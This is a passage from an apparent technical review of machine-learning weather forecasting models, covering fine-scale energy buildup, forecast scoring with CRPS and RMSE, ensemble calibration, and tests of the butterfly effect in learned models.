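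### Surplus energy at fine scales

Generative models rarely lose fine detail, but they can add too much. This is partly because some models, though not Mosaic, predict only the change from the last state. To move a storm eastward, the predicted change must remove it exactly from its old position, and even a small error leaves a remnant.

Lang and colleagues saw this in an early version of their model. The height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, is normally a very smooth field. In the forecasts it gained energy at short wavelengths first and then at longer ones, until the contour lines on a 300-hour map were visibly wiggly. Their remedy was to strip the fine detail from the old state before adding the change:

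$$x_{t+1} = U(D(x_t)) + f(x_t)$$

Here $D$ reduces the old state to a grid with points roughly 300 km apart, $U$ returns it to the full grid, and $f$ is the network, which must now supply all the fine detail. The spectra then stayed steady as lead time increased, with a slight excess at small scales.

FourCastNet 3 avoids a buildup of energy at short wavelengths by predicting the next state directly. Bonev and colleagues find that this buildup still occurs in both AIFS and GenCast, and they call the fix in AIFS ad hoc.

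In FGN, the surplus is mostly associated with the internal mesh. Spectra of smooth fields have a spike at a wavelength of about 100 km, and 15-day forecasts of humidity high in the atmosphere show a faint honeycomb pattern. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may link neighbouring points too tightly, and suggest trying slightly more of them. FastNet, a deterministic model, also produces a honeycomb, so a mesh can leave such a pattern without any random input.

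One of FGN's separately trained networks also produced unstable forecasts. The team found the problem in that network's average spectra over a validation year and replaced it with a network trained from a different random start. Good scores from one training run therefore do not guarantee that another run of the same training procedure will produce a stable model.

### Adding generated detail to a smooth forecast

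Another approach keeps the deterministic model and generates only what it leaves out. Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *ArchesWeatherGen*, using a 1.5° grid and 24-hour steps. They first trained a deterministic network on squared error, so it predicts roughly the mean of the possible next states. They then subtracted its forecasts from ERA5 and trained a generative model on the differences, or residuals. This model uses flow matching, a variant of diffusion that also turns noise into a sample in repeated steps.

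In the ideal case, the damped forecast and the residual are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the full natural variance. In the earlier example, the forecast has 0.36 of that variance and the residual has the other 0.64. The next day's step starts from the combined state, with its detail restored, so smoothing does not build up.

Splitting the forecast into a mean and a residual saves computation because most of the change over 24 hours is predictable. A generative model trained from scratch would spend much of its training learning the mean, which a deterministic network can learn with less computation. Couairon and colleagues estimate that their model took about 20 times less computation to train than GenCast, although much of that saving comes from its far coarser grid. Generating the residual is still the slower part of forecasting, taking 3.5 seconds per forecast day compared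 with 0.25 seconds for the deterministic network.

The main difficulty is overfitting. A deterministic network fits its training years better than new ones, so its residuals for the training years are too small. A generative model trained on these residuals would add too little detail and spread. Couairon and colleagues counter this partly by fine-tuning the generative model on 2019, a year the deterministic network had not seen, and by increasing the noise.

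*Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) applies the same design to daily averages. It uses the mean of four deterministic networks with 85 million weights each and a generative model with 45 million weights. Developers also use the design to add kilometre-scale detail to coarse forecasts.

### Limits of denoising models

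Repeated refinement is slow, so several groups have looked for faster methods. FGN makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, about eight times faster than GenCast, even though its network is larger and takes twice as many time steps. *Tyche* (2026) describes a related family of models that still turn noise into weather, but in a single step.

Diffusion models can stay stable over long forecasts, though not all do. *AERIS* (Hatanpää, Ku and colleagues, 2025) reports that GenCast's sampler becomes unstable beyond two weeks on a 0.25° grid. The paper's own diffusion model, which has more than a billion weights compared with GenCast's 57 million, stayed stable for 90 days on the same grid.

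Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay identify a weakness in the noise. Noise in a standard diffusion model is equally strong in every wave, but in turbulent flows the short waves are far weaker than the long ones. If the power of a wave falls with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-\lambda}$, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$R(k) = \frac{A}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{1}{k^{\lambda}}$$

where $s$ is the share of the signal's power that remains at a given stage of the noising process, $A$ is a constant and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With $\lambda = 3$, a wave ten times shorter than another has a thousandth of its ratio. Noise hides the short waves almost immediately, so through most of the process the network has nothing to learn about them. Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay call this spectral collapse.

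Their remedy adds most of the noise near the end of the process. An exponent $\gamma$ controls the delay, where $\gamma = 1$ gives the standard schedule and larger values add the noise later. They tested it on simulated two-dimensional turbulence in forecasts of 2,000 steps. The error in the spectrum fell from 96.3% with the standard schedule to 10.2% with $\gamma = 5$, but the relative RMSE, the usual accuracy score, fell only from 1.37 to 1.29. At $\gamma = 6$ and above, training became unstable and the spectral error rose to more than 1,400%.

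They also retrained the network to remove the noise in a single step, a method they call lazy diffusion. It had a spectral error of 22.7% and used about a thousandth of the computation. The retraining uses squared error, so it works only if the possible next states cluster around a single one. That assumption is safe for very short time steps, but less safe for a 12-hour weather forecast.

The theory explains why fine scales are hard to learn, but it doesn't predict whether a model will have too much or too little energy at those scales. In the turbulence test, the standard model had far too much energy at short wavelengths, by more than a factor of ten at the shortest. In a second test, on surface currents in the Gulf of Mexico, it had too little.

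These results do not carry over directly to GenCast, which has a different noise schedule. About a third of its training examples have noise weaker than the typical 12-hour change, as do the last six of its sampler's 20 noise levels. Fine waves in smooth fields such as pressure are much weaker than that change, so noise could hide them until the last few refinements. Retraining GenCast with a later noise schedule would show whether this masking contributes to its surplus of fine-scale energy.

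## Forecast scores compared

GenCast's developers tested it on 2019, a year they had kept out of training, using 50 ensemble members to match ENS. They compared the CRPS of the two ensembles for 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GenCast scored significantly better on 97.2% of them (97.4% in the preprint, *GenCast*). The largest gains, 10 to 30%, came mostly in the first three to five days.

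The targets behind these percentages are far from independent, because a forecast that gets the wind right 1.5 km up will usually get it right 3 km up as well. A win also counts the same whether the margin is 1% or 30%. The developers left rain out of the main results because they did not trust ERA5's rain data. GenCast's ensemble mean had a significantly lower RMSE than ENS's on 78% of targets, fewer than for the CRPS, so part of the CRPS gain probably came from a better description of the uncertainty.

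GenCast's spread was close to its error, as it should be. The developers also checked calibration by ranking the real outcome among the 50 members for each forecast. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it falls in every position equally often, from below the lowest member to above the highest. Both GenCast and ENS came close to this.

### Ensembles from perturbed starting states

The preprint also compares GenCast with an ensemble made from GraphCast. GraphCast is deterministic, so each member needed a slightly different starting state. The developers created these with disturbances that represent the uncertainty in ERA5, and had to add their own random noise to get enough spread. GenCast had a better CRPS than this ensemble on 99.6% of targets. The GraphCast ensemble beat ENS on only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times. It was also overconfident, as the real outcome too often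 fell at or beyond the edge of its members' range.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of generative training, because GraphCast also takes shorter steps than GenCast, uses a different network and was trained on three-day rollouts, which smooths its forecasts. For the published version of the test, the developers made a closer match by removing the noise input from GenCast's network and training it as a deterministic model with 12-hour steps. They again perturbed the starting states.

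This second ensemble was better than ENS or competitive with it on 82% of targets. That figure includes near-ties, so it is not strictly comparable with the 27%, but near-ties cannot explain so wide a gap. Much of the GraphCast ensemble's weakness must have come from something other than deterministic training, and the three-day rollouts are a likely cause. The second ensemble was still overconfident, and GenCast beat it on 99% of targets.

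The second test does isolate the effect of generative training, but only for ensembles whose spread comes entirely from the starting states. It does not show whether deterministic networks could do better with another source of spread.

### Newer generative models

The method behind WeatherNext 2 beat GenCast on nearly all measures, and WeatherNext 3 has since overtaken WeatherNext 2. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) found that the model's CRPS in tests on 2024 was about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's for most variables above the surface. They equate this with about six more hours of useful forecast, gained in little more than a year. Physics-based forecasting has historically gained about a day per decade.

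Some of the improvement comes from new data. WeatherNext 3 uses hourly weather satellite images as well as ECMWF's analyses, and its gains were especially large for humidity in the middle and upper atmosphere, which these images show well. For surface variables, some of the improvement also comes from the model's finer grid. WeatherNext 3 still led when the team scored both models only at the grid points they share, but by less.

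The team also compared the operational versions of the leading models from 1 July to 11 August 2026. In the first forecast week, WeatherNext 3's CRPS above the surface was about 10% lower than that of AIFS ENS, which ECMWF had upgraded in May. At weather stations, AIFS ENS scored about the same as WeatherNext 2 on temperature and slightly worse on wind. Six weeks of one season is a small sample. ECMWF had also changed its physics-based model in May, and WeatherNext 2, unlike the other two, had not been trained on analyses from the new version.

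These tests compare whole systems, which differ in data, size and training method. In *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) kept most of the system fixed and varied the training method. Their model, ATLAS, forecasts on a 1° grid, and a second network then restores the 0.25° detail. They trained the forecasting network in three ways: with diffusion, with the CRPS as the loss, and with stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion that starts from the current weather instead of pure noise.

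All three versions beat ENS over most of the 15 days. Against GenCast, the results differed:

| Version of ATLAS | CRPS compared with GenCast | Time per six-hour step |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolants | Better to about day 7, then no significant difference | 94 seconds |
| Diffusion | About equal, but worse for the height of the 500 hPa surface | 88 seconds |
| CRPS training | Worse for two days, better around days 8 to 10 | 3.3 seconds |

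The choice of training method affected ATLAS's speed far more than its accuracy. The three versions differ in other ways too, because the CRPS version has more weights and trained for twice as long. The test used 28 starting dates in 2020, so it could miss small differences late in the forecast. Kossaifi and colleagues did not compare ATLAS with AIFS ENS or WeatherNext 2. They credit its skill mainly to scale. Its networks have billions of weights, compared with GenCast's 57 million.

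The CRPS version also had too little spread. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that training lowers the members' errors more readily than it pushes the members apart. The WeatherNext 3 team instead blames overfitting, because a network that learns its spread from its small errors on the training years will have too little spread on new weather. To compensate, WeatherNext 3 randomly switches off parts of the network. During training it switches off the same parts for all members, so the network does not learn to rely on this as a source of spread. In a real forecast it switches off different parts for each member, which widens the spread.

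### Ensembles from separately trained networks

Differences between deterministic networks can give an ensemble a second source of spread. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Huge ensembles*, trained 29 networks of the same design, each starting from different random weights. They minimized squared error over single six-hour steps and avoided longer rollouts to limit smoothing. Each network has 1.1 billion weights and took 16 hours to train on 256 graphics processors.

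They also perturbed the starting states with disturbances that grow quickly. They added smooth noise to an earlier state, ran the network with and without it, shrank the difference to a set size and added it to the next state. After a few rounds, the fastest-growing patterns dominate. Each of the 29 networks then ran once with the result added to the starting state and once with it subtracted, producing 58 members.

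Ensemble members from 29 networks with identical starting states were too alike in the first days, and members from one network with many starting states were too alike at three to five days. Combining the two methods brought the spread close to the error at longer lead times, but for most variables it was still too small early on. The team trained 34 networks, and the preprint *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) reports that the spread five days ahead stopped growing at about 29 networks.

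Deterministic networks can form a calibrated ensemble, at least by the global ratio of spread to error. But on 732 starting dates in 2020, the ensemble's CRPS was 12 to 18 hours behind that of ENS for four of five variables and matched it only for the eastward wind near the ground. Good calibration does not guarantee an accurate forecast. An ensemble that drew its members at random from past weather for the same time of year would be well calibrated but would contain no information specific to the week being forecast.

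The ensemble members lost some detail in the first 24 hours, and their spectra then stayed constant to day 15, as expected from single-step training. Of three network sizes tested, the largest lost the least detail and produced the most spread. The ensemble's main advantage is that it takes little compute to run, which allowed Mahesh and colleagues to run 7,424 members in a later study of rare events.

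### Lagged ensembles

Lagged ensembles are a simpler method that needs only an archive of single forecasts. In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz and colleagues used lagged ensembles of nine forecasts, like those used to test the retrained versions of GraphCast. Four of the nine start after the nominal starting time, so the method cannot produce live forecasts, but it treats every model the same way and needs no tuning.

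For January to October 2018, GraphCast's single forecasts had a lower RMSE than those of Pangu-Weather and HRES, and the gap widened at longer lead times. As lagged ensembles, the three had almost the same CRPS, and Pangu-Weather had the best CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa surface at many lead times. The members of GraphCast's ensemble differed too little from one another relative to the size of their errors.

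The tie with HRES is evidence that deterministic networks are no worse than a physics-based model for building an ensemble. It does not show that they match generative models or ENS, whose many members are designed to represent the uncertainty. Brenowitz and colleagues warn that lagged ensembles may favour deterministic models over generative ones, and recommend ordinary ensembles for a final comparison.

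### How much smoothing lowers the error

GraphCast's advantage in RMSE can come from placing weather systems better or from damping the ones it cannot place. Damping a full-strength wave to match its correlation $\rho$ with the truth lowers its expected squared error from $2(1-\rho)$ to $1-\rho^2$, so the RMSE shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{2(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

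| Correlation with truth | Reduction in RMSE from damping alone |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0 | 29% |

Damping has almost no effect on a model's score while the forecast is good, but a large effect near the limit of predictability. A smooth model's scoring advantage over a sharp one should therefore grow with lead time, even if the two predict equally well.

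Meteorologists call a forecast's variability its activity, and there is a trade-off between activity and accuracy. Brenowitz and colleagues measured it by training one network on progressively longer rollouts, from a single six-hour step to 11 steps. With each extension, the RMSE of the network's single forecasts fell substantially, but the spread of its lagged ensembles also fell and their CRPS improved much less. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy came from lower activity. They also found that a finer internal grid gave more spread but no clear gain in skill. The finest grid took 89 hours to train, compared with 7 or 8 for coarser ones.

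One of two methods meant to remove this advantage from comparisons of single forecasts is to smooth each forecast with the filter that lowers its squared error the most. After such filtering, the error of each wave depends only on how well the forecast places it. GraphCast's developers filtered both GraphCast and HRES this way in 2023, and GraphCast still had the lower error on most targets.

Selz and colleagues instead make ECMWF's control forecast as smooth as the learned model before comparing their errors at each scale. If both forecasts of a wave have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their squared errors differ by

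$$2\sigma(\rho_1-\rho_2)$$

so the forecast with the higher correlation wins. This leaves the learned forecast as its users receive it, whereas optimal smoothing alters both.

A model can have better single-forecast skill at long lead times because it artificially reduces variance or because it has a higher correlation, which also lowers the error. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that any such advantage comes from reduced variance. GraphCast still leads after optimal smoothing, which suggests that its correlation is higher. The near-tie among lagged ensembles suggests that the remaining lead is small. These results are compatible because a model can lead on most targets by narrow margins.

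Neither correction tests whether a forecast is realistic. Smoothing HRES makes the comparison of errors fairer by removing the storms and fronts that make HRES useful.

### Too little spread costs little

The CRPS penalizes a blurred ensemble only mildly. In the bell-curve example, an ensemble with half the correct spread has a CRPS 8% worse than a calibrated one, and an ensemble with 80% of the correct spread has a CRPS 1% worse. The leading models' CRPS values differ by 5 to 10%, which could come from better prediction, better calibration or both, so the CRPS needs to be read together with the ratio of spread to error.

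*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) scored several models' forecasts of the Indian monsoon by their typical error, false alarms and missed events, and separately by the probabilities they gave. Fifteen days ahead, FuXi-S2S, a model for longer-range forecasts, beat the baseline on the first three measures, but its probabilities were worse than the baseline's. GenCast, NeuralGCM and ECMWF's ensemble had skill on every probabilistic measure at that range, although most models gave probabilities that were too high.

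### The reference data

A forecast's score also depends on the data used as the truth. GenCast's developers scored GenCast against ERA5 and ENS against ECMWF's operational analyses, so that neither was penalized for starting from a different kind of data than it was scored against. ERA5 has less fine detail than the operational analyses, which makes it easier to predict and may have helped GenCast. ENS may also have had an advantage, because the analyses it started from could use observations up to two hours later than those available to GenCast.

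Scoring against a single analysis also favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times. At the starting time, an ensemble whose members all equal the analysis gets the best possible score, even though the analysis is uncertain. ENS deliberately starts its members from different states, which worsens its score there. ATLAS had its largest lead over ENS, nearly 50% in the CRPS of surface winds, at the start, when little forecasting has taken place. This probably reflects the different starting states more than skill. Its lead of more than 10% over the first six days is better evidence of skill.

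Weather stations provide a more independent test. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues held back 5% of stations from training and scored the models on them. At short lead times, WeatherNext 3's special output for station temperature had a CRPS up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and 40% lower than ENS's. The comparison with ENS exaggerates the benefit to the public, because weather services have long used statistical corrections to fit their forecasts to stations, whereas the ENS forecasts in this test had only a simple adjustment for altitude.

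The measured improvement in rain forecasts depends heavily on the reference data. At short lead times, WeatherNext 3 lowered the CRPS by up to 60% against a satellite-based rain estimate, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. The model was also trained to predict the satellite estimate, so the largest gain is the least independent. The gauge test is independent, but it used 24-hour totals while the other two used six-hour totals, and gauges cover the world unevenly. The team also stopped at 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably. Wessel and colleagues examine learned models on record-breaking heat, where averages over all weather are also a poor guide to performance.

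### What scores at single points miss

To test regional patterns as well as single points, GenCast's developers repeated the comparison over circular areas of the sizes later used to test FGN. GenCast beat ENS on 98.1% of targets for the average value in each area and 97.6% for the highest value.

The ensemble made from the deterministic version of GenCast was competitive with ENS or better on 86% of the area averages, but on only 50% of the area maxima. Smoothing should have this effect, because spreading a storm over a wider area lowers the peak wind but barely changes the average wind there.

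The developers also turned wind forecasts into estimates of power at 5,344 wind farms and added up the output of nearby farms. For the first two days, the CRPS of GenCast's totals was about 20% better than that of ENS, while the deterministic version improved on ENS by far less. Scoring these totals, like scoring the area averages, tests whether a forecast captures how winds in different places vary together. The estimates used winds 10 metres above the ground, although most turbines stand closer to 100 metres.

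WeatherNext 3 scores well at single points, but its individual ensemble members still have the honeycomb pattern seen in FGN, most clearly in rain and in the station output. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pointwise CRPS, which lets the model score well without correctly representing how the weather in different places varies together. The pattern is more visible in the more accurate of the model's two main rain outputs. When the team averaged rain over larger areas, they still found no systematic loss of skill compared with ENS.

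In the station output, each member tends to be too warm or too cold over the whole globe at once, and this bias changes abruptly every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. The jumps largely disappear from the median and other statistics across the members, so they hardly affect an estimate of the chance of frost in one town. But hourly estimates of a country's heating demand from individual members would contain sudden jumps that no real weather caused, because the bias has the same sign everywhere and adding up many towns would not cancel it.

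## Tests of physical behaviour

The sudden jumps in WeatherNext 3's station output show that forecast detail can look right on any one map and still not behave like weather. Tests of physical behaviour measure how fast two nearly identical forecasts drift apart and how the energy at each scale changes. They also check whether the winds match the pressure field and whether the simulated atmosphere conserves mass. In most of these tests, learned models behave realistically at wavelengths above 1,000 km but much less so below about 400 km.

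### How tiny errors grow

In the atmosphere, the "butterfly effect" means that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, however small the initial errors. People often use the term more loosely, for any sensitivity to small changes. In 1969 Edward Lorenz used a simple model of turbulence to show that small-scale errors spread to larger scales very quickly. Even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

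The power spectrum explains why a limit can exist. A wave loses its shape in roughly the time that the winds at its scale take to cross it. If energy falls with wavenumber $k$ as $k^{-p}$, this time is

$$\tau(k) \propto k^{(p-3)/2}$$

For the shallow range, where $p = 5/3$, halving the wavelength multiplies the time by 0.63. If an error takes one such time to spread from each wavelength to one twice as long, it spoils a given wave within 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … ≈ 2.7 times that wave's own time, however small the scale at which it began. For $p = 3$ all the times are equal, so confining the error to smaller scales can delay the damage without limit. Bolgiani and colleagues found no $k^{-5/3}$ range in ERA5, so the usual training data contain little of the motion that limits predictability.

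In simulations, the process has three stages. Tiny differences between two nearly identical simulations first grow extremely fast in thunderstorms, where rising moist air releases heat, and after 6 to 12 hours the clouds in the two simulations have nothing in common. The outflow from storm tops and gravity waves (ripples in the air's density layers) then carry the differences away from the storms. Finally, the differences grow within the large-scale flow until they reach the size of the planet.

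Today's forecasts skip the first two stages of error growth. The uncertainty in their starting states is large enough to grow directly in the large-scale flow, where it doubles about once a day. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would take over only if this uncertainty were reduced to about a tenth of its present size.

Whether small errors grow faster than large ones affects how far better observations can extend a forecast. If errors double daily whatever their size, each tenfold cut in the starting error adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 days to the forecast. If smaller errors grow faster, each cut adds less than the last, and the forecast range approaches a fixed limit.

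### Perturbations a thousand times smaller than usual

Selz and Craig tested for the butterfly effect in the same six learned models and four versions of ICON whose spectra they compared. They took five samples of ECMWF's estimated uncertainty in its own analysis, shrank them to 0.1% and added each to the starting state, giving five ensemble members per model. The reference was the version of ICON with a 2.5 km grid, which simulates thunderstorms directly. Its members started from a one-day forecast by the same version, so that small-scale motions had already developed.

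They measured the spread of the members with the difference kinetic energy of the winds about 9 km up:

$$\mathrm{DKE} = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v)$$

In the reference, the variance across the ensemble members grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Because variance is a squared measure, the typical wind difference grew about 300-fold, from a thousandth of today's starting uncertainty to roughly a third of it. At the ordinary rate, the difference would have grown by about 40%.

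The coarser versions of ICON started somewhat more slowly but behaved the same way, even at 80 km, where ICON is about as smooth as most of the learned models. Smoothness alone therefore does not remove the butterfly effect. The coarse versions represent storms with a parameterization, which evidently responds strongly enough to tiny changes to start the rapid growth.

Among the learned models, Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast growth, nor did FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when run on an ordinary processor (CPU). GraphCast and GenCast showed some, as did FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a graphics processor (GPU). Selz and Craig then checked five other signs of the butterfly effect. One concerns the divergent wind, the part that flows in towards a point or spreads out from it, as at the top of a storm. The rest of the wind, the rotational part, swirls around highs and lows.

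| Mark | ICON | Learned models without fast growth | Learned models with fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Ordinary rate, or a slight decrease | Faster than ordinary, by widely varying amounts |
| Where differences appear | In areas of rain | Where the members of ECMWF's ensemble differ | Almost everywhere, like noise |
| Correlation with the pattern in ECMWF's ensemble | About 0.2 | Above 0.5 | Varies |
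| Scale of the largest differences after 12 hours | Smaller than at the start | Larger than at the start | Often smaller, because of noise |
| Share of growth due to the divergent wind | Over 50% | 30 to 40% | Under 50% |
| Limit of predictability | 12 to 13 days | None | 15 to 17 days for GraphCast and NeuralGCM, unclear for the others |

For the last row, Selz and Craig repeated the runs with ten sizes of perturbation, from 0.1% to 100% of today's uncertainty, and continued them for 45 days. They counted the days until the spread reached a quarter of its final level. Their index of predictability is

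$$1 - \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

where $m_0$ is the forecast time gained by shrinking large perturbations and $m_1$ the time gained by shrinking small ones. An index of 1 means that further cuts gain nothing, so a limit exists. An index of 0 means that every cut gains as much as the last. It was close to 0 for the learned models without fast growth, which implies that better starting data could extend forecasts forever. The 2.5 km version of ICON was too expensive for these long runs, so the 20 km version took its place.

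### Growth that depends on the processor

Running the same cases on a CPU eliminated the fast growth in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM and reduced GraphCast's spread by a factor of about five. Learned models usually calculate with fewer digits on GPUs, and the rounding errors can be larger than the 0.1% perturbations. Some GPU calculations also give slightly different answers each time. Selz and Craig could not run GenCast or Aurora on a CPU, so the origin of GenCast's noise is less certain.

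The differences between members also stopped growing too early. In the real atmosphere, they grow at each wavelength until the members are uncorrelated, when the difference kinetic energy is twice the kinetic energy at that wavelength. In the noisy models, the fine-scale differences levelled off at least ten times lower.

After about two days, all the models had similar growth rates because slow growth in the large-scale flow dominated by then. Forecasting centres already start from this regime, where the extra noise is far too small to matter. Selz and Craig therefore see no sign that the missing butterfly effect harms ordinary forecasts. They suspect it might in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America or tropical cyclones that turn into mid-latitude storms, when small-scale errors may already affect forecasts far downstream. In research, though, anyone who used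 Pangu-Weather to estimate the benefit of near-perfect observations would get a far too optimistic answer.

The reference in this experiment is a simulation, since nobody can observe two atmospheres that started 0.1% apart. The reason to trust it is that four ICON grids, other physics-based models and Lorenz's theory all agree. The learned models give results that differ from one another, and sometimes the results from a single model are inconsistent. One starting date and five ensemble members are enough to show differences of several orders of magnitude, but not to rank GraphCast against NeuralGCM.

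The experiment is least informative about generative models. Selz and Craig gave every GenCast member the same random numbers, because different ones would have produced a spread much larger than the perturbations. Users never run GenCast that way, so its physical behaviour in normal use has to be judged from ordinary ensembles.

### Noise in generative ensembles

*A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast's 2021 forecasts of winds near the jet stream, about 9 km up, with those from HRES and ENS. GenCast's ensemble spread grew realistically at the scale of large weather systems but too slowly at the scale of the planet.

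The forecasts differ at scales below about 400 km. At the shortest wavelengths, energy falls with lead time in HRES and ENS but drifts upward in GenCast, whose spectrum flattens into a plateau. The flattening is already present after the first 12-hour step.

GenCast's Typhoon Hagibis forecasts closely match ERA5's spectra, but this does not contradict Kim and colleagues' results. Price and colleagues compared humidity, while Kim and colleagues examined wind at jet-stream level. Faint noise is also visible only at wavelengths where the true field has very little energy.

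To test whether the extra energy is real weather, Kim and colleagues separated the wind into its rotational (swirling) and divergent (spreading) parts. At large scales the rotational part is far stronger, because the Earth's rotation makes air flow around highs and lows. Random winds drawn independently at each grid point would have equal energy in the two parts. GenCast's mesoscale winds also had equal energy in both. This alone would be weak evidence of noise, because gravity waves give real mesoscale winds a large divergent component too. Combined with the plateau and the upward drift, it points to noise.

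The noise is visible on maps. Kim and colleagues mapped how sharply the wind's kinetic energy changes from place to place. In ERA5 and the physics-based forecasts, the maps show thin filaments along the edges of the jet stream. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of the study for general readers, compares GenCast's map to static on an old television. GenCast's mesoscale winds are also only weakly linked to the large-scale flow, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the model misrepresents how air flows over mountains.

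Chen and colleagues found the same flat mesoscale spectrum in four versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS, which is not a diffusion model. Both models draw independent random numbers at every grid point. They suspect that this noise is the cause, because energy did not build up at the shortest wavelengths in FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, the two models they tested whose random fields vary smoothly in space. The models also differ in loss, grid and network, so the comparison is only suggestive. Retraining AIFS ENS with spatially smooth noise would test the explanation directly.

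Smooth noise has not solved the problem for NeuralGCM either. After its first step, the spread among its members was almost the same at all wavelengths shorter than about 400 km, as in pure noise. At 400 km the spread was less than a tenth of that in ENS, and it did not grow to the expected level. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the model adds noise when it encodes the starting state and because its training loss leaves out waves shorter than about 500 km (above wavenumber 80).

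Unlike GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3, NeuralGCM's ensemble lost fine-scale energy during the forecast, roughly as ENS did. Chen and colleagues describe this decline as the transfer of energy to longer waves, while *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* attributes it to dissipation, the loss of energy to friction and mixing. Either process would lower the energy at short wavelengths, so these measurements cannot distinguish between them. The decline also occurs in HRES, which starts without the extra disturbances of an ensemble, so the fading of those disturbances cannot fully explain it. The purely learned models evidently lack some process that removes fine-scale energy in physics-based ones.

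### Coarse training data as a cause

Every learned model in Selz and Craig's experiment was trained or fine-tuned on analyses or reanalyses. These differ from the true atmosphere by the full present-day uncertainty, which is a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the experiment. Training on squared or absolute error then favours a forecast close to an average over that uncertainty, and perturbations this small hardly change the average. Selz and Craig conclude that the models without fast error growth behave as expected from their training data and loss.

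Hassanzadeh and colleagues also blame the data, but for a different property. They argue that the cause is coarse-graining, which means leaving out small scales, short time intervals or some of the variables. They tested this on a miniature atmosphere called the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, for which complete data exist. Eight slow variables $X_i$ sit on a ring and stand for large-scale weather. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, which stand for small-scale processes. In the usual form of the system, the slow variables follow

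$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = X_{i-1}\,(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2}) - X_i + F - \frac{hc}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{32} Y_{i,j}$$

The first term moves disturbances round the ring, the second damps them and $F$ supplies energy. The sum is the effect of the fast variables, where $h$ sets the strength of the coupling, $c$ the speed of the fast variables and $b$ their size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same design and the same squared-error loss, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. Within each group of six, the networks differed only in their training data, which contained either the slow variables alone or all the variables, at intervals of 1, 5 or 10 steps of the numerical solver.

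The network with the coarsest data made accurate forecasts, but tiny errors in its starting state grew at the same rate as larger ones. Small errors grew about eight times as fast in the true system. In the network with complete data, tiny errors grew rapidly, as in the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the coarse-data network's.

The backward networks provide a second test. Predicting the past should be nearly impossible in a system with friction or mixing. When heat spreads through a metal bar, a temperature wave with wavenumber $k$ fades as

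$$e^{-\kappa k^2 t}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how well the bar conducts heat. Running time backwards reverses the sign, so any error grows as $e^{+\kappa k^2 t}$, and the finest errors grow fastest. Numerical solutions of the Lorenz 96 equations do blow up when run backwards. The network with complete data did so as well, while the network with the coarsest data predicted the past with some skill.

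A network trained on ERA5 with 24-hour steps behaved like the coarse one, remaining skilful for 9.1 days into the future and 6.5 days into the past. A forecast counts as skilful until the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal in the height of the 500 hPa surface falls to 0.6. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a wider gap with data from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. The effective atmosphere these networks learn from coarse data is therefore easier to reverse than the real one, though not fully reversible.

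### Pangu-Weather at shorter time steps

Pangu-Weather's four networks allow a similar test on a real forecasting system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously on its own, rather than combining time steps as Huawei intended. With 24-hour steps, small perturbations grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size, and forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small perturbations grew fast and approached the behaviour of ICON, with differences that were largest at small scales at first and then spread to larger ones, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

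This result is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 experiment because shortening the step changes the number of runs as well as the data. A two-day forecast takes two runs of the 24-hour network but 48 runs of the one-hour network, and each run adds error. Huawei provided the short-step networks only to fill the gaps between longer steps, because they are less accurate. The fast growth could therefore come partly from the network amplifying its own errors.

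Some details support this suspicion. At the finest scales, the spread of the one-hour forecasts eventually exceeded the highest level that real weather differences could reach, and the early growth did not always occur where it was raining. Hassanzadeh and colleagues took steps to control for processor noise, but they call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect. They also note that hourly ERA5 data are very coarse compared with the time steps of a physics-based model.

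Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the rival explanation, averaging over possible outcomes, as the main cause. Their Lorenz 96 networks all used squared error, yet those with nearly complete data showed rapid growth, so squared error alone does not suppress it. However, complete data at every solver step leave almost no uncertainty about the next state, so there is almost nothing to average. The experiment removes coarse data and averaging together, and cannot show which matters more.

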